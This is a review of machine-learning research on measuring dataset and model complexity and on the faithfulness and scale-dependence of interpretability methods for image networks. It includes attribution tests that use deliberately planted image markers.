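| Feature overlap (F3) | For each input, find the range of values that both classes share. F3 is the smallest share of examples inside that range for any single input. | Boundaries that depend on several inputs together. One outlier can also widen the range. |
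| Linear error (L2) | The share of examples that a linear classifier gets wrong | The width of the gap between classes that a straight boundary can separate |
| Borderline points (N1) | Link all examples into a tree with the shortest possible total length. N1 is the share of examples with a link to the other class. | It can be high for easily separable classes if examples lie closer to the other class than to their own. |
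| Nearest-neighbour error (N3) | The share of examples whose nearest neighbour has a different label | It depends on how one measures distance. |
| Inputs per example (T2) | The number of inputs divided by the number of examples | The labels, and redundancy among the inputs |
| Class imbalance (C2) | How unequal the classes are in size | Where the examples lie |

These measures can give conflicting results for the same data. Suppose the examples fill a square whose diagonal separates the classes. Each input alone takes almost its full range of values in both classes, so F3 is close to 1, its maximum. But a linear classifier makes no errors, so L2 is 0. Lorena and colleagues recommend using several measures together. They all measure only what *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* calls "apparent" complexity, because a finite sample may miss parts of the true boundary.

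*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) proposes a measure for image datasets called label sharpness. With two classes, it equals 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images that have different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times as high in seven sets of medical scans as in four sets of ordinary images. This makes sense because a small tumour can change a scan's label while changing few of its pixels.

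Konz and Mazurowski trained six convolutional networks on these datasets. The networks tended to do much worse on scans than on ordinary images with a similar intrinsic dimension and the same number of training examples. Label sharpness is a plausible explanation, though Konz and Mazurowski accept that other differences between the two kinds of image may contribute. The sharpness score depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabelled near-duplicate could greatly increase it.

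### Information content

One measure of a dataset's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes how its labels depend on its inputs. Lorena and colleagues explain that, at worst, the program has to list every example with its label, but a regularity in the data allows a shorter one. As with a network's weights, researchers cannot compute this shortest length in general, but compression gives an upper bound on it.

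This bound can be far too high. An ordinary compression program finds no pattern in a thousand encrypted blank images and hardly shrinks them, yet a short program containing the key could reproduce every file. The compressed size of a photograph also reflects details irrelevant to its label, such as the exact position of every blade of grass behind a dog.

Even the exact Kolmogorov complexity would not measure how hard the information is to use. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) also use encryption as an example in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. An encrypted photograph contains as much information about its label as the original does, and a program that labels it only needs an extra decryption step. But learning from such images would be much harder for a network without the key.

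Fel and colleagues therefore use a quantity called V-information, which measures how much an input x helps a limited family of predictors V to predict a quantity z:

V-information = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

H_V(z) is the lowest average loss that predictors in the family V can reach without seeing x, and H_V(z | x) is the lowest they can reach when they see x. With linear predictors, V-information can be near zero for an encrypted image and high for the original.

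One study scored the complexity of 10,000 features in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, where a feature is a direction in the activations of the next-to-last layer. A feature counts as simple if a linear predictor can already read it from early layers. Simple features included colours and lines, while complex ones included ears and structured objects. The scores depend on the network as well as the images, so they don't measure the complexity of the data alone.

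### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a dataset has eight examples at positions 1 to 8 on a line. Their labels, in order, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Shuffling the labels gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Measure | Original labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Classes | 2 | 2 |
| Examples per class | 4 | 4 |
| Feature overlap (F3) | 0 | 4/8 |
| Lowest error with a single cut | 0 | 3/8 |
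| Borderline points (N1) | 2/8 | 8/8 |
| Changes of label along the line | 1 | 5 |

Shuffling the labels does not move the examples, so their intrinsic dimension is also unchanged. But a ReLU network that fits the shuffled labels has to compute a more complex function. Its output must cross the threshold between the classes every time the label changes, and it can cross only once within each linear region. The shuffled labels therefore require at least five linear regions, compared with one for the original labels.

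*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports a similar experiment on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image a random label, without changing the architectures or hyperparameters. This is nearly the same as shuffling the labels, except that the class sizes can change slightly. The table shows the results without regularisation. Random guessing would score 10% on the test images.

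| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels (%) | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
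| Fully connected, 1 × 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random labels for 50,000 images contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, and no rule can shorten the list by much. The networks had to store nearly all of it in their parameters. With the true labels, they could rely at least partly on patterns that also hold for new images. Yet training accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the complexity of the learned function. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this result was awkward for classical theory because networks that could learn only simple functions should have failed to fit the random labels.

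Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise. Noise is harder to compress than any photograph, but the network started to fit random labels sooner on noise than on real photographs. They suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. More complex inputs can therefore make labels easier to memorise.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the learned functions more directly. Their critical sample ratio is the share of images for which a small change to the pixels alters the network's predicted class. A high ratio means many images lie close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was much higher for networks trained on random labels or noise images than for networks trained on the real data. The measured ratio depends on how large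 a change the researcher allows and on whether the search finds a change that alters the prediction.

### Easy and hard pairs of classes

*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that had the same architecture and input size but different tasks. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and learned to tell apart two classes from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The researchers chose an easy and a hard task by calculating how similar the images in each pair of classes looked. For MNIST, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9.

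They then altered the trained networks in five ways, without any retraining:

- They removed the smallest weights.
- They replaced every weight with +1 or −1, depending on its sign (binarisation).
- They added random noise to the weights.
- They flipped the signs of the smallest weights.
- They shuffled the weights, following seven schemes that each preserved different properties.

Binarisation reduced the accuracy of the hard-task networks to about chance, while the easy-task networks lost much less. When the weights that had been small before binarisation were removed from a hard-task network, its accuracy suddenly recovered, and at some levels of pruning it was more accurate than the equally pruned network that had not been binarised. This is probably because binarisation makes the smallest weights as large as the rest, including those whose signs are little more than noise. Shuffling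 the sizes of the weights without moving their signs had little effect on the easy task, but schemes that moved the signs reduced accuracy to chance.

Jankowski and colleagues also trained networks on every pair of MNIST digits. Test accuracy was above 98% for all pairs, so it barely distinguished them. After binarisation, accuracy hardly changed for the networks trained on 0 and 3, but fell to around 50% for those trained on 1 and 7. Jankowski and colleagues propose this drop in accuracy as a measure of task complexity. Across the pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the drop after shuffling the sizes of the weights.

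The two drops are correlated, but this doesn't establish that either one measures the difficulty of the task, since both come from damaging the same kind of network. The comparison of easy and hard pairs is better evidence because the pairs were chosen by the similarity of their images, but it covers only two pairs per dataset. The results were similar with 32 or 128 hidden units and with other activation functions.

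The results fit the idea that harder tasks lead to higher effective complexity. A binarised network needs one bit per weight instead of the usual 32, so a network that survives binarisation has a much shorter approximate description. But Jankowski and colleagues did not test whether people found the easy-task networks easier to understand. They also tried the same alterations on DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, and found its early layers more fragile than its late ones. They used only one task there, so this result does not show how data complexity affects the network.

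### Datasets for producing and testing explanations

Concept-based explanations describe a network in terms of concepts people already use, such as "bed" or "sky". To produce them, researchers run the network on a probe dataset, a collection of images labeled with these concepts. This dataset is usually not the one the network was trained on.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept the network fixed and changed the probe dataset. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. They tried three methods:

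- A simple regression predicts the network's answer from the concepts in each image. With ADE20k, it explained the class "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal" and "ice-rink", among others. With Pascal, it gave "plaything" and "road".
- NetDissect gives a unit the concept that best matches the image regions where the unit is most active. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was "pool-table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal.
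- TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two datasets' directions was below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that NetDissect can explain the same unit differently depending on the dataset it uses, for example as detecting pool tables with one and horses with another. The unit could respond to both, but the score for the other dataset's concept was usually too low for NetDissect to count it as a match. The researchers suspect the explanations differ because the datasets have different distributions. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

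The concepts can also be harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation for "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen-door", all of which were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognised these objects and then used them to classify the scene.

More recent work examines the effect of sampling. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error in scores that match units with concepts. One such score is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. With 95% confidence, its error is at most

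√(log 40 / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that contain the concept. For dogs, this gives 0.04 with all of Pascal and 0.14 with all of ADE20k, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many images. A large probe dataset can therefore still be a poor one for rare concepts.

Yan and colleagues also drew 100 random resamples from a probe dataset and relabelled the units of a ResNet-50 with each. NetDissect's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that uses an image-and-text model to choose labels. Every resample contains roughly the same mix of images, so this test can't show how the labels would change with a different probe dataset. The earlier comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues tests that more directly.

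Similar problems arise with language models, where a probe is usually a small classifier used to detect a concept in the model's activations. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used one language model and one prompt to write all the examples for training and testing its probes. It cautions that the test accuracy may therefore not show how well the probes work on other text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such probes can find only concepts for which someone has labelled data.

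Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible for explaining one network, but it creates a problem for experiments that vary the training data. If each network has probe images that match its own training set, a difference between their explanations could come from the networks or from the probe images. If all the networks share one probe dataset, it will resemble some networks' training data more closely than others'.

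## An attribution study built on the four factors

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, used the survey's four factors to design an experiment on attribution methods. They trained four networks of different sizes with the same framework, optimiser and dataset, using the number of parameters as the measure of model complexity. They also trained one architecture on three datasets. They concluded that data complexity affects the faithfulness of attribution methods more than model complexity does.

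The study compared ten attribution methods. Saliency scores each pixel by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared are variants of these methods. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the image with its response to a reference input. Occlusion slides a square across the image and records how the prediction changes. LIME and Kernel SHAP alter random parts of the image and estimate from the outputs which parts matter.

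### Why random deletion beat the attribution methods

A common way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to delete the features it marks as important and measure how far the predicted probability falls. He et al. tried this on a network that had classified a piece of code as vulnerable with a probability of 100%. Deleting the 20% of words that Saliency ranked highest lowered the probability by 72.33 percentage points, and deleting those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13. He et al. call this problem "random dominance", because the random choice scores best even though it uses no information about the network and so cannot be the most faithful explanation.

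They found the same problem with photographs. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted probability fell when they deleted 10% of the features from images given to a ResNet18.

| Dataset | Smallest drop for any method | Largest drop for any method | Drop after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.51 (VarGrad) | 75.71 (Occlusion) | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.15 (LIME) | 53.11 (Saliency) | 64.58 |
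| Tiny ImageNet | 43.01 (LIME) | 68.46 (Saliency) | 67.35 |

On MNIST, every method did much better than chance. On CIFAR-10, random deletion beat all ten methods, and on Tiny ImageNet it beat nine. He and colleagues suspect that images with deleted features are too unlike the training images, so the network reacts to the deletion itself. They ran a detector for unusual images on CIFAR-10, and it flagged 10% of the ordinary test images and 64% of those with deleted features.

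A poor result against random deletion can also mean that the explanation is bad. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) scores methods by how fast the prediction falls as pixels are removed, with lower scores being better. On a DenseNet, Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, scored 0.544, while random pixels scored 0.508. But Rollout, a method for transformers, scored 0.221 against 0.480 for random pixels, so this kind of test can distinguish some explanations from random deletion. In the study by He and colleagues, the problem is more likely the test, because all ten methods did better than random deletion on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10.

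He and colleagues also rejected a test that pastes only the marked features onto a black image. Their stronger reason is that the detector flagged 99.99% of these images as unusual. Random dominance does not explain the decision, because every method beat random selection on both photograph datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, Kernel SHAP raised the predicted probability by 15.26 points, compared with 0.22 for random features.

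Other researchers have tried to repair deletion tests instead of replacing them. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes the ROAR method, which retrains the network on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAD fills in the missing pixels and avoids retraining. But according to He and colleagues, a retrained network may keep its accuracy by relying on weaker features that remain, even if the deleted ones were important to the original network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, still raises the concern about unfamiliar inputs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still ranks methods by deletion and insertion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent.

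### Three tests based on trends

The replacement tests by He and colleagues compare a curve for the network's behaviour with a curve for the explanations. Two of the tests use a backdoor, a response that researchers deliberately train into a network. He and colleagues put a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelled them all as one class. The network learned to predict that class whenever an image contained the square, so the square is a feature the network is known to use.

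- The marker-learning test follows a network while it learns the backdoor. At several points in training, it records the probability of the planted class and the share of the square that lies within the 10% of features marked as most important. Both should rise together. (He and colleagues call this the evolving-model-with-backdoor test.)
- The partial-marker test uses a network that has already learned the backdoor. It reveals 10% of the square, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and again compares the probability with the share of the square that the method marks. (Their name for it is the partial-trigger test.)
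- The loss-trend test needs no backdoor. It saves copies of a network during ordinary training and measures how much the loss, and the set of marked features, change from one copy to the next. Explanations should change a lot while the loss is changing quickly and settle down as it levels off. (They call it the evolving-model test.)

Each test's score is the Pearson correlation between the two curves. For the probabilities P and the marked shares S, this is

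r = cov(P, S) / (σ_P · σ_S)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The score is 1 if the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and −1 if they fall on a descending one. In one example of the partial-marker test, Integrated Gradients scored 0.948 and Saliency scored −0.880, which means that Saliency tended to mark less of the square as more of it appeared.

A correlation does not measure the size of a change. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, a method that marks 20%, 40% and 60% of the square scores 1, and so does one that marks 2%, 4% and 6%. This matters on CIFAR-10, where the methods marked no more than about 20% of the square in the partial-marker test. Marking 10% of the features at random would cover 10% of the square on average.

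The loss-trend test has a different limitation because it doesn't measure whether the marked features are the right ones. Turning every heatmap upside down would leave the overlap between successive heatmaps, and therefore the score, unchanged.

He and colleagues checked whether the tests pick out good explanations by training a ResNet18 on images of aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. The network identified 90.10% of backgrounds shown alone but only 58.45% of objects shown alone, so it relied heavily on the background. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared did better than Integrated Gradients on the trend tests. Its heatmaps also matched a mask of the background more closely, with a similarity score of 0.81 against 0.25.

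This gives the tests some support, but it compares only two methods on one network, and the mask is an imperfect standard for judging heatmaps. When He and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the network's predictions followed the background in only 64.55% of cases. The objects evidently still mattered, so a heatmap that marks both the sky and the aeroplane may be correct.

### Results for four networks

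He and colleagues trained all four networks on CIFAR-10. The table lists their sizes, their accuracies, and each test's score averaged over the ten attribution methods.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Marker-learning | Partial-marker | Loss-trend | Mean of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2,296,922 | 94.73 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet121 | 6,956,298 | 95.21 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
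| ResNet18 | 11,173,962 | 94.83 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | 23,520,842 | 94.54 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The networks differ about tenfold in parameter count but by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the differences in their scores. The scores do not rise or fall steadily with size. The largest network has a higher mean score than the smallest, but ResNet18, the second largest, has the lowest.

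The two ResNets are the only pair from one family. ResNet50 has twice as many parameters as ResNet18, and all ten methods have a higher mean score on it. If larger networks were harder to explain, one would expect lower scores on ResNet50, but one pair of networks is little evidence for a general rule. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) used a different test and found that most methods did worse on a ResNet-50 with wider layers.

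ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 appears in both the network comparison and the dataset comparison, which happens to provide a check on how repeatable the scores are. Its marker-learning scores differ between the two by an average of 0.06 per method and by 0.10 at most. The two comparisons may have used separate training runs or different saved copies of the network. Either way, small differences between networks should be given little weight.

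### Results for three datasets

For the other comparison, He and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on each dataset. They describe data complexity by image size, number of colour channels and number of classes.

| Dataset | Input size | Classes | Accuracy (%) | Marker-learning | Partial-marker | Loss-trend | Mean of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 × 32 × 1 | 10 | 98.0 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
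| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 10 | 95.0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 | 200 | 65.5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Mean scores differ by up to 0.26 between datasets and by up to 0.15 between networks, which agrees with He and colleagues' conclusion. But the scores do not steadily rise or fall with dataset complexity. The simplest and most complex datasets have the same mean, and the one in between has a much lower mean.

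Only LIME and Kernel SHAP lost faithfulness steadily as the data became more complex. LIME's mean fell from 0.76 on MNIST to 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on Tiny ImageNet. He and colleagues explain that both methods approximate the network from a sample of altered images, and that this approximation gets worse for complex data. LIME's scores on CIFAR-10 improved with more altered images (up to about 500) and more image segments (up to about 70), so more computation might reduce LIME's decline.

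Saliency had the lowest mean of any method on CIFAR-10 and the highest on Tiny ImageNet. He and colleagues call this strange and suggest that richer images may make gradients less noisy and less likely to saturate, or become close to zero even for features that matter.

### Ranking two factors without a common unit

Researchers comparing the effects of two factors have to decide how much to vary each one. Suppose a plant grows 1 cm taller for every extra hour of daily light and 2 cm taller for every extra gram of fertiliser. In an experiment that adds eight hours of light or one gram of fertiliser, light has four times the effect of fertiliser. If the experiment instead adds one hour or eight grams, fertiliser has sixteen times the effect of light. Both results are correct for the amounts tested, but neither shows which factor matters more in general, because there is no standard for how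 many grams of fertiliser to compare with an hour of light.

Parameters and data complexity have the same problem. He and colleagues varied the parameter count about tenfold, but the ViT-H image model has 27 times as many parameters as their largest network. The range of data complexity depends on the measure. At the image sizes in the table, Tiny ImageNet has 147 times as many input values per image as MNIST but only 20 times as many classes. By Pope and colleagues' estimates, the intrinsic dimension of the full ImageNet is only about four times that of MNIST.

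The result also depends on which datasets and networks are compared. If He and colleagues had compared only MNIST with Tiny ImageNet and only MobileNetV2 with ResNet50, the mean score would have changed by less than 0.01 between the datasets and by 0.08 between the networks. Model size would then have seemed more important than the dataset. But some changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, since LIME's score fell while Saliency's rose. The average size of each method's change, ignoring direction, is 0.11 for the datasets and 0.08 for the networks, which are close.

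The conclusion also depends on the test. With the marker-learning test alone, it reverses, because the averages span 0.17 across the datasets and 0.20 across the networks.

The tests' rankings of the attribution methods are better evidence for He and colleagues' view. For any two of the four networks, the rank correlation between the methods' mean scores is between 0.88 and 0.99, so the methods rank in much the same order on all four. Between datasets, the correlation is 0.54 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.04 for MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and −0.47 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. A method chosen using one of these networks would therefore probably suit the other three, but the best method on CIFAR-10 could be a poor choice for Tiny ImageNet.

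This pattern is limited to four convolutional networks and three datasets, but it is useful and does not require measuring parameters and data complexity in the same unit. Some of the study's other results are consistent with it. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.82 for a recurrent network trained on film reviews and 0.45 for a similar network trained to find vulnerable code.

*Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (2021) also found an effect of the dataset, but in tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. The six explanation methods it applied agreed with one another less on more complex datasets. Methods that agree are not necessarily faithful to the model, however, since they can make the same mistake.

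### Other differences between the datasets

Even if the choice of dataset matters, complexity may not be the cause, because MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet also differ in image size, colour, number of classes and subject matter. Tiny ImageNet's images are originally 64 × 64 pixels. He and colleagues list them at 224 × 224, which means about 12 times as many inputs but no more information.

The networks also differ in how well they perform. The one trained on Tiny ImageNet gets about a third of the test images wrong, and its backdoor works 92.1% of the time, compared with 100% on MNIST. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) trains a more accurate and a less accurate network on the same dataset. Researchers could use such pairs here to check how much of a difference in scores comes from accuracy.

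The optimisation process also differed across datasets. He and colleagues trained the MNIST network for 5 epochs (passes through the training data), the CIFAR-10 network for 200 and the Tiny ImageNet network for 50, each with a different learning rate. This was a reasonable choice, because a single setting might have left some of the networks badly trained. But it means the dataset comparison varies two of the survey's four factors at once.

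He and colleagues also varied the marker-learning test, using 5 copies of the MNIST network, saved 50 batches apart, and 11 copies of the CIFAR-10 network, saved 20 epochs apart. Correlations based on so few points are imprecise. For a single pair of curves, a correlation must reach about 0.88 with 5 points, or 0.60 with 11, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

He and colleagues chose the intervals partly so that the network's curve would have the shape the test assumes. When a copy occasionally departed sharply from the expected trend, they replaced it with a neighbouring one. They argue that this removes instability in training and makes the comparison fairer. It also gives the experimenter some influence over the scores, possibly more for some datasets than for others.

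### How a list of factors became a definition

He and colleagues cite the survey to justify their use of parameter counts. They write that model type, the number of parameters, the optimisation algorithm and data complexity all affect model complexity. Of these factors, only the number of parameters differs among their four networks, so they use it "to characterize the complexity of the models".

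The survey does not support this last step. If the other factors are constant, any difference in complexity must come from size, but it does not follow that there is a difference or that the network with more parameters is more complex. Hu and colleagues consider parameter counts of little use for deep networks. They also compare an architecture to a container: expressive capacity is how much knowledge it could hold, and effective complexity is how much a trained network does hold. A parameter count describes only the architecture, and He and colleagues did not measure the effective complexity of their trained networks.

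In a toy example by Fel, adding a neuron lets a network use a simpler method. The larger network splits each input into its positive and negative parts with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which is more intuitive than the smaller network's solution and works better on new data. The example shows that more parameters need not mean a more complicated algorithm, though Fel does not present it as proof of a general rule.

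The other factors were not entirely constant either. All four networks are convolutional and use ReLU, so they share a framework if we follow the survey's broad examples, but DenseNets and ResNets connect their layers differently. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), a network's architecture is a root cause of how noisy its gradient explanations look. The DenseNet's higher scores could therefore come from its connections rather than its parameter count.

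He and colleagues also use "model complexity" more narrowly in their conclusion than the survey does. Hu and colleagues list data complexity as one of the factors that affect model complexity, whereas He and colleagues treat the two as competing factors. In the survey's terms, they compared the effects of training data and model size. A ResNet18 probably has to learn a more complicated function for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes than for MNIST's ten digits. If so, changing the dataset also changed the model's effective complexity, and some of the effect that He and colleagues attribute to data may be an effect of model complexity.

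### Later work with planted markers

No later study appears to have repeated He and colleagues' comparison of data and model size with the same three tests. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) also uses a planted marker, but it does not cite He and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues start with a clean image and a copy that contains the marker. They use an attribution method to pick out the pixels in the marked copy that seem responsible for the planted class, then replace them with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the method has found the marker, this removes it, and the network should return to its original answer. Replacing the pixels, unlike deleting them, leaves no black patches in the image.

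They also measure how much of the marker each method finds, because a method can have a high correlation while covering very little of it. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, methods based directly on gradients tended to score best, while Integrated Gradients and related methods gave more consistent results across datasets. He and colleagues also found Integrated Gradients among the most stable methods on images. Yang and colleagues were surprised that making the marker more visible did not help the methods locate it. They suggest that a network can learn an obvious marker without adjusting its weights very precisely. If they are right, how a network learns a planted marker can affect how well attribution methods find it, so scores from such tests may not apply to features learned from ordinary data.

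## Studies of image models: does size change interpretability?

Chris Olah, known for studying individual units in image networks, drew a curve of how interpretability might change as models get stronger. Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, each coefficient shows how much one input affects the prediction. The curve then drops, climbs until models perform at roughly human level, and falls again as they use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

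Olah has since advised against taking the graph too seriously. In a comment on the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah describes the graph as "a vague intuition" drawn for a talk around 2017.

### What could cause the valley

The curve summarises some informal observations. A model that classifies MNIST digits is easy to understand without a hidden layer, but Olah finds it very hard to understand with one. Large convolutional networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, has quite a few units that people can understand, and InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is even easier to understand.

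These examples do not isolate size, because the data also change from digits to photographs. The last step, from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, goes to a smaller network. PyTorch lists AlexNet at 61.1 million parameters, about nine times as many as GoogLeNet. The "strength" on the curve's horizontal axis is therefore closer to performance than to model size.

Olah originally proposed that a weak model cannot represent the right concept, so it uses a mixture of poor heuristics that is more complicated than the concept itself. A network too limited to recognise a wheel might instead combine dark curves, grey road and the lower half of the picture. Olah now lists other possible explanations too. Networks trained on ImageNet may overfit less than those trained on MNIST, and so learn more general features. Stronger networks may also have less superposition, in which a network stores more features than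 it has units and the units become polysemantic. Overfitting could make superposition worse, because a feature that detects only a few training images is rarely active, so it can share units with other features and rarely interfere with them. Olah also says the pattern may be specific to vision models.

If weak models are hard to interpret because they lack capacity, adding parameters should make them clearer, but if the cause is overfitting, more varied data should help even when the network stays the same size.

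Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the valley exists for language models. In an exchange quoted in the forum post, he says that tiny transformers turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones, whereas tiny image models are hard to interpret. The post's author replies that this could still fit the curve if today's large language models are in the valley. One commenter suggests that image networks must use many parameters to turn pixels into meaningful features, while text arrives in discrete pieces.

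Another commenter questions what the vertical axis measures. If researchers understand 9 of the 10 things a tiny model can do and 200 of the 1,000 things a large one can do, they understand a smaller share of what the large model can do (20% rather than 90%) but more things in total.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret individual units in nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The others were a DenseNet-201, a vision transformer, a ResNet-50, a wider version of it, another version trained to resist adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool a network), and two CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions. The CLIP networks were trained on 400 million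 images, compared with about 1 million for the ordinary ResNet-50.

For each unit, a participant sees nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then picks which of two new images activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues randomly chose 84 units per network and had about 30 people judge each one. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

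All nine networks scored about 80% when the examples were real photographs, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse. The CLIP networks gained nothing from their extra data, although their training objective also differs from the others'. Scores were lower for every network when the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, and they tended to fall as a network's accuracy rose.

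The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images are among the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart with less extreme images. When they took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile, where about one image in a hundred activates the unit more, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples scores fell almost to chance. People had evidently learned what activates a unit most, which is only a small part of its behaviour.

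If Olah's curve is right, the newer, stronger networks should be easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, unless they are already past the peak. The results are therefore evidence against a continuing rise, but not against the whole curve. Almost any result fits somewhere on a curve that falls, rises and falls again, so to test it, researchers would have to say in advance where the peak is.

### Replacing the participants with a program

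Testing every unit of hundreds of networks on people would cost more than a billion dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore wrote a program to do the task. It uses a model of visual similarity to compare the two new images with the examples:

p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The strongly and weakly activating new images are q⁺ and q⁻, the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples are E⁺ and E⁻, and s is the average similarity between an image and a set. The sigmoid σ turns the result into the probability p of a correct answer, and α adjusts the program's confidence. The program is likely to be right if q⁺ is more similar to E⁺ and q⁻ is more similar to E⁻. A unit's score is its average p over 20 such tasks.

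These scores correlate at 0.98 with the human scores for whole networks and at 0.80 for single units, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units would be easiest and hardest, and results from new participants matched the predictions.

Across 835 networks and more than 70 million units, average interpretability scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6, and most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. Because accuracy also depends on the data and the training method, this correlation cannot be attributed to parameter count.

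Within networks, units in wider layers scored higher. The authors take this as a hint that widening a network's layers might help interpretability more than adding new ones. That would fit the superposition explanation, because features have to share units less when a layer has more of them. But they measured each layer's width relative to the rest of its network, and width often correlates with a layer's position.

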